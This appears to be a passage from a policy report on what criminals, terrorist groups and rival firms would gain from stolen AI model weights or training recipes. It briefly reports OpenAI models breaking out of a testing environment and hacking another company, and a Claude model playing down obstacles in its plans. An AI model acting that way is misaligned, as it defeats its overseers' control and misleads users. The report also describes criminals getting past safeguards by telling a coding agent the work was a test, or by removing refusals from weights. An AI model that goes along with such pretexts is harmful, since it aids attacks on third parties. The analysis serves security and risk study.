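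Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the advantage of size by giving mixture-of-experts networks a fixed gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the amount, but both found that the gain rises with the compute budget.

Another objection is that methods may favour scale because developers were scaling. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well in the next, larger run and little reason to perfect methods for small ones. Forethought comes close to this view. It groups improvements into separate pools, and the methods in each pool beat a well-tuned older design only when budgets are large enough. If the objection is right, history is a poor guide to how many good small-scale methods remain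 undiscovered. Epoch AI's reviewer is more doubtful, and asks why researchers have not already found large savings that need no extra compute, if they exist.

The objection matters more for forecasting than for theft. A thief can take only what a developer has already invented, and the leading developers choose their main pre-training methods for enormous runs. A thief with a small computer gets less out of those methods, whether they favour large computers by nature or because of how researchers selected them. The same companies also build small models, and a recipe for one of those might be more useful to a thief with little compute than the recipe for the flagship model.

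The gain at small scale is not negligible either. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing budgets, and 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. A thief with little compute could therefore have gained a lot by stealing the Transformer recipe, but hardly any other recipe from those years would have helped much.

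### Cheaper training for everyone

Better methods spread even without theft, through publications, departing staff and independent discovery. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and methods improved. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too.

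If everyone has the same methods, the developer with the most compute uses each improvement to move further ahead, while abilities that were once exclusive spread to smaller developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors and reach others later. They drew their curves only as illustrations and made no claim about the slopes, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the largest investors gain more from the same improvement.

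Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that equal access to training methods is a simplification, because leaders keep some of their best methods secret. Theft makes access more equal. Suppose a leader uses 100 times as much compute as a thief and also has a secret method that makes compute ten times as effective at every scale. The leader then has 1,000 times as much effective compute, and a perfect theft of the method reduces that lead to 100 times. The remaining gap would be wider if the method worked better at larger scale.

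A gap of that size matters only if better performance is worth having. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain, so smaller developers could catch up. Many uses of AI have a similar point at which a model is good enough. A thief who needs a model for one particular job may not care that a leader has a better one, and the access effect matters more to that thief. But in trading or litigation, where models compete directly, even a slight lead can bring most of the reward.

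### Recipes for finished models

A stolen post-training recipe takes less compute to use, because it can be applied to an open-weight model whose developer has already done the pre-training. The methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned take little compute include fine-tuning, prompting techniques and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

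Several published recipes of this kind take little compute to use. In low-rank adaptation, an engineer freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. A variant stores the frozen weights in fewer bits, so the training fits on less hardware. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, needs no training, so anyone who had known of it before publication could have used it the same day.

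A common rule of thumb is that retraining a whole model takes about six operations per weight per token, or C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Retraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, on a billion tokens of new text (roughly ten thousand books) would take 1.7×10^22 FLOP if every token used every weight. At the rates used above, that is about 12,000 chip-hours, or $23,000. A mixture-of-experts model that used 50 billion weights per token would cost about $400 to retrain on the same text.

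Real projects cost more because chips rarely reach full efficiency on short jobs, the first attempt seldom works, and somebody has to write or collect good examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards its successes, adds the cost of generating many attempts at each task. The tasks can also be very expensive. According to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments for this kind of training.

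The gains can be large. Epoch AI's review cites a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson and others that individual post-training methods usually improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. It also cites a 2025 estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, the gain was about tenfold for the first reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. If a thief could add a tenfold gain to an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the result would match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP without the method. The extra compute would have cost $1.25 billion.

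That calculation overstates the thief's gain. The estimate for reasoning models comes from tests that suit them, and such models use far more compute for each answer. Open-weight developers have also already applied the published methods, so a stolen recipe adds only what they have not yet worked out. That may not be much, since the best open-weight models are a few months behind the closed ones on general tests. The gain is smaller still if post-training methods overlap as much as the pre-training methods that Gundlach and colleagues combined.

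Wallace and colleagues came close to testing the exception when they tried to improve gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own best methods, and they achieved little. A thief with OpenAI's post-training recipe might have achieved just as little. But OpenAI had made that model itself and had presumably already used many of the same methods on it. An open-weight model from a less advanced developer could have more room to improve.

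Forethought reports signs that reinforcement learning teaches small models less than large ones and may fail altogether below a certain size. A small team that had to pre-train its own model might therefore get little from a stolen reinforcement-learning recipe, but one that downloads a model with a trillion weights gets the necessary scale for free and needs only enough chips to continue training it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since developers publish little about how much compute they use in post-training.

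Methods for running models bring a more limited benefit. They help anyone who wants thousands of agents but hardly matter to someone who needs only one. The room for improvement can also be limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level chip software already working at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

### Recipe types ranked by what they demand

The table runs from the recipes that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. Training costs use $2 per chip-hour.

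| Type of recipe | What the thief needs besides the recipe | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffolding | A programmer and access to any capable model, even through an ordinary account | No training, but often more compute per answer |
| Methods for running models | An engineer and a copy of some model's weights | No training; lowers the cost of each answer |
| Fine-tuning on examples | A small team, an open-weight model and good examples | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars |
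| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Experienced engineers, an open-weight model, many chips and a large stock of tasks that software can score | Uncertain; potentially millions of dollars |
| Pre-training improvements that help equally at every scale | A team that can train a model from scratch, and a large dataset | The full cost of a run of any size, usually less a factor under two |
| Scale-dependent designs and complete recipes for leading models | The same team and data at far greater scale, with about 2,900 to 29,000 chips for 100 days | About $14 million to $140 million, after a tenfold saving |

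Reinforcement learning is the hardest method to place in the table. A narrow project, such as training a model to use one piece of software, might take little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, while a leading developer's full programme could take as much as pre-training. If the recipe came with the practice tasks and scoring software, the thief would avoid much of the work that makes this training expensive, and the method would move up the table.

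## What do criminals gain from each?

Criminal groups could afford to run a stolen model and to apply the stolen recipes that are cheapest to use, but they can already get a lot of AI for little or no money. Stealing a model or recipe is worthwhile only if it earns them more than an ordinary subscription, a stolen password or a free download would.

### What criminals already use AI for

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, AI-related cases made up 22,364 of about a million complaints (2 per cent) and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4 per cent). The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, partly because investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. For comparison, losses to romance scams of every kind were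 $929 million, according to IC3's own summary.

These figures are a rough guide at best. They count complaints that mention AI, and some of those victims might have lost their money without it. But the FBI thinks the true numbers may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. People who fall for a convincing fake often never learn that a machine produced it.

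AI developers know less about the losses but can see more of how criminals work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a China-based studio used Anthropic's model Claude to run most of the "people" on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio still had to hire real people for live video calls.

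Extortion has grown more automated too. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* recounts how a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent against at least 17 organisations in 2025 and demanded six-figure ransoms from some of them. A year later, Anthropic was tracking suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Aurora, a ransomware group that locks victims' files and demands payment, used the commercial coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies after telling it that the work was a test, according to IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was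 a 'Test'* (2026).

In these cases, the attackers used the models mostly for labour and speed. Anthropic found that they generally got in by familiar methods, and that people still chose the targets and turned the results into money. It argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but barely changes the possible payoff, so smaller victims become worth attacking.

Models may have begun to contribute more than labour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, and Google may have prevented this by discovering the flaw first. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which is good evidence but not proof. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini,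 Google's own model.

### Accounts, stolen keys and unrestricted services

Many criminals simply open an account. If the developer bans it, they open another. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that register accounts automatically and pool them for many users to share. Bans may stop criminals only briefly. Anthropic banned one reseller platform in May 2026, and its operator regained access within days. That platform served biologists evading regional restrictions, but a fraudster could regain access the same way.

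Criminals gain even more from a stolen API key, a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. According to Anthropic, the thief can resell the key, the victim pays for the compute, and the activity appears to be the victim's. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

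These keys supply a black market in AI access, which iAfrica also mentions in its account of Google's findings. Buyers have little protection. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and sold their account details to other resellers.

Criminals can also buy AI tools made for crime, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has described a maturing underground market for them. A seller can take an open-weight model, remove its refusals and charge for access, so customers need neither hardware nor technical skill. It is hard to tell how much crime depends on these services. Anthropic and Google mostly see activity on their own systems, not gangs running downloaded models privately, so their reports probably exaggerate the share of criminals who rely on the leading companies' models.

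### What stolen weights would add

Stolen weights would free a criminal from account bans and monitoring, but an open-weight model already does that. The open-weight model would be a few months behind the stolen one in ability, which hardly matters for fraud. The dating apps needed passable conversation at an average of about two messages a second, and one rented server running a free model could probably have handled that.

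Stolen weights are also worse than a stolen key in some ways. The thief has to pay for chips to run them, and the data centre that rents out the chips has a record of the customer. Hijacking a cloud account would avoid the bill, but the thief would be keeping a valuable file on a machine that the account's owner could reclaim at any moment. The main advantage of weights is that they keep working after the theft is discovered, whereas the victim can cancel a stolen key.

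Hosting costs would not stop a successful gang. It could run one copy of a very large model for $2,100 a day, or about $250,000 over four months. One financially motivated group that Anthropic tracked sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data taken from a single victim. A payment of that size would cover four months of hosting several times over.

Government attention would be a more serious problem. American security agencies have already issued a public warning about distillation, and they would probably devote much more effort to finding a gang that had taken a leading model's weights. Ordinary extortionists benefit from investigators having so many other cases, but this theft would make the gang a high priority. Foreign intelligence services might also try to take the file, and a criminal gang is poorly equipped to keep them out.

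The best reason for a criminal to take these risks is a model's hacking ability. In the cyber operations it investigated, Anthropic found malicious use of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of the more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work. Someone with the weights could remove many of those safeguards. The lack of Fable and Mythos cases is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it restricted access to Mythos, so fewer criminals may have had the chance to try it.

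### Unreleased models that find software flaws

Stolen weights would be worth most to criminals if the model was unreleased and unusually good at finding software flaws. Criminals could use it to look for flaws that few defenders had the means to find, until a comparable open-weight model appeared. That took about four months in the case of Mythos Preview. Unreleased models can already be very good at hacking. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

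At least one criminal group has tried to get hold of such a model. The Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies, then turned to the AI industry and attacked about thirty companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Access need not mean stealing the weights. An outside tester's working login would have let the group use the model without paying to host it, at least until someone noticed.

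Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, disputes that the most advanced models make so much difference. He called the discussion around Mythos "fear-mongering" and said existing models from Mistral and from American and Chinese companies could already detect vulnerabilities. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), which quotes him, is about a competing product. But the criminals' zero-day gives his argument some support, as does the lone political hacker, who used an ordinary Claude model to exploit a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites.

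What criminals would gain also has a practical limit. They seldom run short of ways to break in, because stolen passwords and unpatched systems still work. Anthropic describes one attack that went from a single stolen developer's credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A stock of unknown flaws would help most against well-defended targets such as banks, or in an attack that uses one flaw to enter thousands of systems at once. Even then, criminals would have to negotiate with the victims and launder the payments, so a gang's income would not grow in proportion to the number of ways it had to break in, although it could do enormous damage.

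### Selling or ransoming weights

A gang with no use for a model could sell it, or threaten to publish it unless the developer paid. Weights are easier to sell because the seller can let a buyer test the model before handing them over. But the buyer cannot stop the seller from keeping a copy and selling it again, and the price will fall as free models catch up. A developer that pays a ransom also cannot check that every copy is gone. It might still pay the ransom to delay publication of a model that it considered dangerous or that was about to earn it a lot of money.

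Criminals can also extort money over weights without stealing them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ransomware designed to lock trained models and the data behind them. Researchers at Sysdig, the security company where Clark works, saw no sign that the attacker had copied any data. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which roughly indicates what a victim without backups might pay. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so the estimate may be too high. A leading developer very likely keeps backups of its weights and would have more to fear from their publication than from a locked file.

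### Stolen recipes as merchandise

Criminals can do little with a recipe for training a leading model except sell it or demand a ransom for it. They could use some cheaper recipes themselves, such as scaffolding that lets a model carry out an attack in steps. But free versions exist, and Anthropic found that several operations it investigated used public frameworks of this kind or adaptations of them.

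Recipes are harder to sell than weights. A buyer cannot judge a secret method without reading it, and after reading it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. The seller can show file names or a few samples, but these prove only that some files exist, and the important part may be missing.

Two thefts in 2026 show how this trade works. The first involved Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Mercor confirmed a major breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. A group called Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March that it had taken 4 terabytes of data, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. It offered the data at auction, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup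 Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. Some allegedly stolen material, including information from the chat service Slack, then appeared on a leak site (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). It is unclear whether anyone bought the rest.

It is also unclear how much of a recipe the thieves obtained. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed AI developers' criteria for selecting data, instructions for labelling it and training strategies. The possibility alarmed Meta, and OpenAI began an investigation but did not pause its projects with Mercor. The harm to Mercor's workers is better documented. The company faces at least seven class actions over personal information, including biometric data and screenshots, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

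In May, a group called TeamPCP offered what it said were 450 of Mistral's code repositories, about 5 gigabytes, for roughly $25,000. The group said the files included internal code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with its software kit for developers but said its core systems and user data were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. When the offer first appeared, there was no public evidence that the files were genuine, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. It is unknown whether anyone paid for them. The same campaign also took data from two OpenAI employees' devices, according to SOCRadar, a security company. Claims of stolen code need checking. In September, Mistral disputed another offer, this time of its full source code,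 and said it had found no evidence of a breach, according to Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*.

The price is surprisingly low for part of a recipe from a company valued at €12 billion. TeamPCP asked $95,000 for 3,800 repositories from the code-hosting company GitHub, according to Hackread, and GTG-50020 asked 60 to 100 times the Mistral price for one victim's data. These are asking prices from different sellers, so they are weak evidence of what buyers would pay. But they fit how criminals usually make money from data. A company that has lost customers' records may pay to limit lawsuits and embarrassment, while only a few organisations could use training code. TeamPCP may also have doubted that its files contained anything important.

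Criminals have an established trade in passwords and keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group says TeamPCP made money from the credentials it stole in the LiteLLM attack by working with ransomware and extortion groups. A gang may therefore come across a recipe while looking for credentials to sell. Both the Mercor and the Mistral attacks began with compromised software from outside the victim's core systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include checks on suppliers in the third of their five security levels for recipes. This level adds protection against organised criminals and insiders, and they think ordinary companies can probably achieve it.

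TeamPCP threatened to publish the Mistral files for free if no one bought them. Publishing them would earn the group no money directly, but it would make its next threat more believable. It would also let any competitor study the code without dealing with a criminal.

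## What do terrorist groups gain from each?

A terrorist group could use stolen weights but would find most recipes worthless. Small groups that want to cause mass casualties are also central to the argument that weight theft endangers the public, because they may lack only the expertise, which a model might supply. Criminals want money, which mass killing rarely brings, and states can hire specialists.

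Anthropic tests its models against a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold, as a precaution. It listed the protections it applies to such models: filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can bypass the filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, monitoring of threats, quick responses to new ways around the safeguards, and security against weight theft. All of these except the security against weight theft work only while Anthropic runs the model.

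Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A thief with the weights would get the model without Fable's safeguards and without applying for Mythos.

The argument for guarding weights against terrorists depends on a group succeeding at four steps: obtaining the weights, running them, getting help that it could not easily find elsewhere, and carrying out an attack.

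### Obtaining and running the weights

Few terrorist groups have the ten experienced professionals that RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, and some developers say they already defend against attackers at about this level. In May 2025 Anthropic described measures to protect its weights from non-state thieves, including limits on how fast data can leave its network and a requirement that two people authorise an action. xAI has said that a motivated non-state attacker could not steal its critical model information, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls this claim "very implausible".

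A terrorist group would therefore probably depend on someone else's theft. It could try to buy the weights from a criminal gang, but selling to terrorists would bring the gang even more attention from intelligence agencies than the theft had. A friendly state could hand over a copy, but it would lose control of the file and might be blamed for an attack. The state could help more safely by giving advice, or by running the model itself and passing on the answers.

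Terrorists would most plausibly get stolen weights through a public leak, because they would never have to meet the thief. An activist might publish the weights on principle, or an extortionist might do so after a developer refused to pay. A developer worried about terrorism therefore has to keep out even thieves who have no interest in terrorism.

Some people have had unfiltered access to a leading model without stealing anything. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors that vetted them had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker. Leaked weights would give a terrorist group more lasting access, because a developer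 can close a gap like this once it notices but cannot recall a leaked file.

Running the model is the easiest step. A group needs only one copy, which costs roughly $1,000 a day to run on rented chips, and an engineer who can set it up and remove its trained refusals.

Open-weight models make even a leak less important. A weapons programme can take years, so a patient group could wait a few months for a free model to match the leaked one. Stolen weights would keep their value for longer if open-weight developers removed dangerous biology from their training data. A free model might then match the stolen one in most subjects but still be much less useful to a terrorist.

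### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Language models help substantially on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of on-screen tasks. The models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. They made no clear difference on a long virology task where both groups were given the key research paper, which suggests that some of the benefit came from helping novices find the right information.

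Laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do it. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory with safety training but no other instruction. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together model how a researcher produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

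Participants in the AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the group had much the same help as someone with stolen weights.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. AI helped most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

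So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what a terrorist would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. But a terrorist group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might get better at using the models.

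A later analysis suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for a task that involved choosing and joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle. But only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

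If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it suggests that better advice could have made a large difference on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

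### Tests of newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly covered planning. *Section 2*, which summarizes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which biologists wrote virology protocols. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent on paper. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two research-planning exercises with the next version. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models, without human partners, on planning ordinary laboratory work with DNA.

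| Models tested | Who did the work | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices, about half with AI | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Biologists | Written virology protocols | Fewer critical errors than with the older Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's science fellows | Design on paper | Plans only marginally feasible |
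| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 32 participants in two exercises | Research plans written in 16 hours | 27 said the task was impossible without the model; no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | The model alone | 50 tasks in planning laboratory procedures | Passed 27% |

None of the newer tests put novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model, so nobody knows how the 2025 result would change. The models are clearly better at planning, but they still make mistakes that a novice is likely to miss. *BenchBench-Cloning* found that a failed plan usually looks complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knows the work can see what is wrong. Anthropic similarly noticed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's advice tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

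People with some training may therefore gain more than novices. In another of Anthropic's tests, teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Some teams included plant-disease specialists and others only general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come sooner. The biological misuse Anthropic has reported fits this view. All five cases it described in September 2026 involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). An outside reviewer quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* linked them to state-sponsored programmes, not terrorists.

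Robots could eventually reduce the need for practical skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then completed a harmless DNA procedure in all three attempts. People still had to show the model its programming errors, and a terrorist group would need the robot and the rest of the laboratory.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it can be to carry out an attack, even with money and trained staff. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as a failure, although it was the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have had. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) found in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* that the cult struggled with its other weapons projects too.

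The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. That year its members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The substance was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

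Aum did more damage with chemicals. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, thought skill partly explained the difference. Growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon.

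Danzig's point makes the laboratory trial less reassuring, because that trial tested only biology. There is much less evidence about how far AI helps with chemical weapons. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on three chemistry experts, who disagreed. Two thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. But it criticised the company for consulting so few people and for not having an independent body check its conclusion.

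It is hard to say whether a modern model would have rescued Aum's biological programme. The cult had people with scientific training, who seem to benefit most from these models. A model's advice might have shown them that their methods were not working, or it might have falsely reassured them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tends to start with optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until the user challenges it.

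Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that Aum also kept trying despite repeated failures. A group that persistent could use a model for years and learn from its mistakes. But such groups are very rare. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, one by Aum and one by whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

### What a recipe would add

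A stolen recipe for a leading model would be almost useless to a terrorist group, which could neither pay for the training run nor staff it. A group with that much money would do better to hire biologists and use a free model.

The exception is a cheap method that strengthens a dangerous skill in an open-weight model. The group would still need good training examples, and only people who already had the skill could write or check them. The method would be much more useful if the thief had also taken the examples.

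Even then, the gain might be small. Most of the improvement that Wallace and colleagues achieved in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, and a terrorist group can do both without stealing a recipe.

Specialised biology models could be another exception. These tools predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules, and some developers withhold details of how they built them, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would reduce what a thief gains by stealing the withheld details. A tool that designs molecules is also of little use to someone who cannot make or test them.

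### How much protection the risk justifies

Those who favour strong protection argue that even a small chance of a very large disaster is worth preventing. Suppose a leak raised the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 10,000 a year. The expected loss would be 100 lives a year, enough to justify substantial spending on security. If a free model with the same abilities was due six months later, the leak would add about 50 expected deaths in total. But if the added chance was one in ten million a year, the expected loss would be one life every ten years. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so people who agree about the laboratory evidence can still disagree about how much protection is worthwhile.

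In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The original trial's estimate was only 1.4 times. Forecasters had also overestimated how well that trial's participants would do, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so their estimate of the wider risk deserves caution.

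Sceptics reply that most groups still lack the practical skill to use information from a model. The lack of attacks gives them some support. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that, after the Tokyo attack, several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. They were wrong, but those years came before capable AI models, and the predictions failed partly because so few groups tried.

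In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the sceptics rely too much on a lack of laboratory experience as a barrier to misuse. Writing for SecureBio and drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, they say a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but needs years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They also argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, but very few participants in either group completed all the core tasks.

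Not everyone who wants stronger security thinks current models would make terrorists much more dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that letting extremists have the current models' weights would raise biological risk "somewhat", but expects future models to be much more dangerous. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat in the future, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Developers need to improve their security before that danger is proven, because new defences cannot protect weights that have already leaked.

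## What do commercial competitors gain from each?

A rival AI developer has the chips, data and engineers that criminals and terrorist groups lack, so it could make good use of stolen weights or a stolen recipe. But it also has customers and investors to lose, and the victim can find it and take it to court. Its gain from a theft therefore depends heavily on whether it can use the stolen material without anyone noticing.

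### Selling a stolen model

If a company sold access to a stolen model, the model's owner could open an account and test it with the secret phrase that Banerjee describes. Retraining might weaken the model's response to the phrase, but a thief who doesn't know the phrase can't check whether it has.

Even if a stolen model has no hidden marker, its owner might recognise it by its habits, such as odd mistakes it repeats on the same questions. Software companies have caught copying this way before. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by a lawyer at a Boston firm, reports that a court let Autodesk's claim against a competitor proceed in 2015 partly because the two products had identical bugs. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence between language models, since a model trained on another's answers may learn to make the same mistakes.

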